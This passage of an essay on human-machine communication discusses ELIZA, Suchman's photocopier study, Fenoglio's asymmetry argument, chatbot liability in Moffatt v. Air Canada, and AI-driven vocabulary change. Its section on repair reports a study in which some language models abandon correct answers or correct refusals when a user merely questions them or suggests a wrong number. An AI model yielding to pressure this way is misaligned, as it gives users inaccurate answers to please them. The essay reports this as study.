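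Conversations with ELIZA could stay coherent for some time and so satisfy Bodon's rule, but the person did all the interpreting. She also could not tell when ELIZA had misunderstood her, because almost any reply from a therapist can seem to have a point.

### The photocopier that could not hear

Misunderstandings are easier to see when people are trying to complete a task. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985), an anthropologist, studied people using a large photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She had already spent about twenty hours watching people struggle with the same model in offices, after Xerox heard complaints that it was too complicated. For the new study, the copier had an "expert help system", a program that gave instructions on a screen.

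The user began by answering questions about her originals and the copies she wanted. The program selected a plan for the job and displayed it one step at a time. Sensors registered some of the user's actions, such as putting paper in a tray or closing a cover, and each change brought up the next instruction. The program also checked the steps backwards from the last one and resumed at the earliest step that still needed doing. If the user had already loaded her document, the program skipped that instruction, which could make it seem to have been paying attention.

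Suchman videotaped people who had never used the system. Some worked in pairs, so they told each other what they thought was going on. She transcribed the recordings in four columns. Two contained what the users said and did, separated by whether the machine could register it. The other two contained what the machine did and the designers' reasons for it. This let her find where the users' view of the job stopped matching the program's plan.

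In one recording, two people wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The instructions were to load all the pages together, but they put in only the first, perhaps because older copiers took one page at a time, and pressed Start. The machine made four copies of the page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the screen. It showed a message that the copies had been made, and she said, "Okay." She then took out the first page and put in the second. The program was still at the last stage of the finished job, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She answered that she had done so, and had put in the second one. The users were waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program would not continue until someone emptied the tray.

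In this recording, the users and the designers interpreted the message saying that the copies had been made in reasonable but incompatible ways. Each new instruction also seemed to confirm that the previous step had gone well, as a new question from a human instructor would. The recording is a good counterexample to Bodon's claim that when people communicate with a machine through a screen, everything is explicit and little is left to interpretation.

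Suchman contrasts such cases with ordinary conversation. In one example she quotes from a study of medical interviews, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, his feet don't hurt, but they sometimes swell. The doctor realises that he doesn't know the word and explains that it means the heart beating very fast. The patient then says he has never had that. He had thought his first answer was perfectly good, and the doctor noticed the misunderstanding only because she could compare that answer with what she had meant to ask.

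The copier had no comparable way to detect what its users intended. They had to work out the designers' plan from the instructions, while the program only matched a few physical changes to that plan, so in the study the users did nearly all the interpreting. But much of the difficulty arose because the machine could detect so little of what was happening. A human helper would have understood exactly what had gone wrong from the user's question about "four of the first". A language model given that question and a description of how the copier worked could probably have explained the problem to her too.

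### How language models respond to a challenge

Linguists use the word *repair* for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Asking "Who?" is an example, and so is the doctor's explanation. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether language models respond sensibly when a user signals that something may be wrong.

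Researchers gave five models 5,111 short mathematical problems. Of these, 2,511 had a definite answer and 2,600 lacked some necessary information, like a question about how many loaves a baker has left when nobody has said how many she sold. The models solved between 85 and 98 per cent of the solvable problems. They dealt properly with only 18 to 45 per cent of the others, where the right response was to give no number. Often a model mentioned that information was missing but gave a number anyway.

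Lachenmaier and colleagues then challenged every answer in three ways. One challenge was "Are you sure?", another was to repeat the answer and ask whether it was correct, and the third was "Shouldn't it be 36?", although 36 was not the answer to any of the solvable problems. This produced 76,665 replies. The ranges in the table cover the three challenges.

| Model | Kept a right answer (solvable problems) | Corrected a wrong answer (solvable problems) | Corrected a wrong answer (unsolvable problems) |
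|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 99% | about 5–10% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% or more | about 5–10% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% | 13–46% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | up to 62% | about 20–30% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% | 45–52% |

A good conversational partner would, when challenged, keep right answers and correct wrong ones. GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost always kept right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes on solvable problems but also abandoned between a third and nearly half of its right answers. With either kind of model, a user who asks "Are you sure?" learns little from the reply unless she can check the answer herself. When the user suggested the number 36, Phi-4 also gave up about 23 per cent of its correct refusals to name a number, compared with about 3 per cent after the other challenges.

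These results give some support to the idea of a joint check, because a bare question often led the DeepSeek model to find its own mistake. Mostly, though, the user still has to judge which of two answers to believe. The experiment was also harsher than an ordinary conversation, because the challenges were scripted and a real user would usually say what was bothering her. For the best models, the correction percentages on solvable problems rest on few cases, since Claude got only about fifty of these problems wrong. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

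Lachenmaier and colleagues also discuss earlier research on models that ask for clarification. Doing so improved the models' programming, but they often asked general questions that missed the actual problem. People tend to stop trying to clear up a misunderstanding after one or two attempts, whereas models asked more and more questions as the conversation went on.

Long conversations create a problem like the one at the photocopier, where an early mistake went unnoticed and spoiled later steps. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that models rely too heavily on their own earlier mistakes and have trouble recovering from them. In some cases, researchers could remove all of a model's previous replies without making the conversation worse. That would be strange between two people building an understanding together, since each would normally need to remember what the other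 had said.

### Is the asymmetry permanent?

Better models might do more of this work, and exchanges like the student's about her title are already routine. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no such improvement would make the exchange equal. He describes conversation with a language model as a new type of language-game in which only the human is responsible for what counts as right.

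The argument combines Wittgenstein's account of rules with two later theories. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete only when the receiver understands something by it, whatever the sender had in mind. On this view, a machine can take part in communication without having a mind. The American philosopher Robert Brandom describes the commitments speakers make to one another. Someone who says "The last train leaves at eleven" commits herself to its being true, and others may ask how she knows, rely on what she said, and blame her if they are stranded. Brandom calls keeping track of such commitments *scorekeeping*.

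Fenoglio gives three reasons why conversation with a model is asymmetric. Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness. Only people are accountable for what follows when someone acts on an answer. And a model's output counts for something only if people respond to it, even by rejecting it. He thinks that rules do develop during such a conversation, but that only the person follows them, while the model's sentences prompt her to form and revise them.

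Fenoglio's account differs from Bodon's, in which both sides build the meaning, and from Suchman's. Suchman found an asymmetry by studying recordings, and one could reduce it by giving the machine a microphone. Fenoglio says that his conditions hold however capable the system is, and that no behaviour could show that a model has made a commitment. So none of the experiments on repair can count for or against his thesis, which is about what we call a commitment. Wittgenstein would have called this a matter of grammar.

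The condition on accountability is the most convincing. If a model tells a traveller the wrong time for the last train, she can reproach only the people who made it, offered it to her or passed it on. The condition on correctness seems too strong. A model may tell a user that her sum is wrong, show her where she forgot to carry, and keep to its correction when she objects. Fenoglio can reply that the correction has force only because the user accepts it, but a human tutor's correction may also have no effect on a pupil who ignores it. The tutor differs from the model in accountability, because she can complain, mark the work down or refuse to go on, and her pupil owes her an answer.

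The condition on uptake does not easily account for models that act. If a model deletes the wrong files overnight, it has made a mistake that matters before anyone has read its output. Fenoglio could rightly say that the owner's purposes make the deletion a mistake. But then a model's output can have a standing that depends on human purposes without depending on anyone's response to it.

He also leaves open whether future institutions could let people hold machines to what they say. If they could, the asymmetry would last only as long as present practices do. People would have to treat a machine's promises differently, for instance by letting it hold money to pay compensation, and it is hard to say in advance whether we would then call them promises.

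### Who answers for what a machine says

Bodon and Fenoglio agree that people are responsible for what machines say, but they give different grounds. Bodon distinguishes causes from reasons and says that only people can give the reasons for a machine's action. This argument works for a program whose engineers wrote each rule, but less well for a language model, because its developers often can't say why it produced a particular sentence.

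Responsibility does not have to depend on such an explanation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was contrary to the airline's rules. Nobody at the airline had a reason for telling him this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Without needing to find a reason for the chatbot's answer, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him, because a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot.

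Fenoglio's grounds fit this case better, since he places accountability with those who deploy a system or act on its answers. But holding people rather than machines responsible does not settle how to divide the blame among them. With Tay, the users who set out to corrupt it bore some of the blame, and so did the company that had released a chatbot anybody could train in public.

### How people's own speech changes

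Floyd is more interested in what people say to one another when machines are present than in what passes between a person and a machine, which is why she calls the imitation game an experiment in phraseology. Turing's 1948 chess experiment needed two players and an operator for the paper machine, and Floyd thinks its point lies partly in how these three people interacted. This is weak evidence for her view, since Turing needed an operator only because he had no computer that could play chess.

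Other passages she quotes support her better. In his wartime paper on mathematical notation, Turing proposed listing the forms of expression that mathematicians commonly used and finding out what they really meant. He wanted any reform to be mild, and wrote that "No democratic mathematical community would stand for" a single cast-iron system. In a 1947 lecture, he predicted that mathematicians might refuse to give up work that machines could take over. They would surround it with mystery and make excuses "couched in well-chosen gibberish". Here Turing expected machines to change how people talk to one another, even when no machine takes part in the conversation. He clearly thought about such changes, but it remains conjecture that he designed the game of 1950 to study them.

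Researchers have recently begun to measure a change of this kind. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies", much more often than people used to. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which such words suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used other data to estimate how common the words would have been without ChatGPT, a method known as synthetic control, and attributed the rise to the model.

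Speech is better evidence than writing of whether people have adopted the words that language models favour. An analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024, so "delve" in an abstract may have come from the model. A podcast guest may also be reading from a script that a model helped to write. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore looked at unscripted speech. Most of the words associated with AI had become more common there too, but the rise was moderate and much smaller than in writing. Some of these words may have been spreading before the models amplified them. The study could not establish the cause, because nobody can observe the same years without language models.

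The words may plausibly spread through conversation, since people tend to adopt their partner's vocabulary. Earlier experiments found that they do so more when they believe the partner is a computer. Someone who normally says "sofa" may write "couch" to a shop's chatbot after it has used that word. Here the person adjusts to the machine, perhaps because she expects it to be less able to process a different word.

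People also influence the models' choice of words, however. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises research that traces the models' frequent use of these words to the stage of training in which people rate answers. The preferences of a fairly small group of raters may thus have reached millions of speakers through a machine. This supports Bodon's claim that conversations with machines are not isolated acts, and Floyd's that people's ways of speaking change around them. It gives less support to the idea that people and machines jointly create meaning, because a word can become more common without being used differently. A lecturer who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT still means by it what earlier speakers meant. People who say that a program is "thinking", by contrast, may be extending the word to something new, but counting how often they say it would not show whether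 they are.
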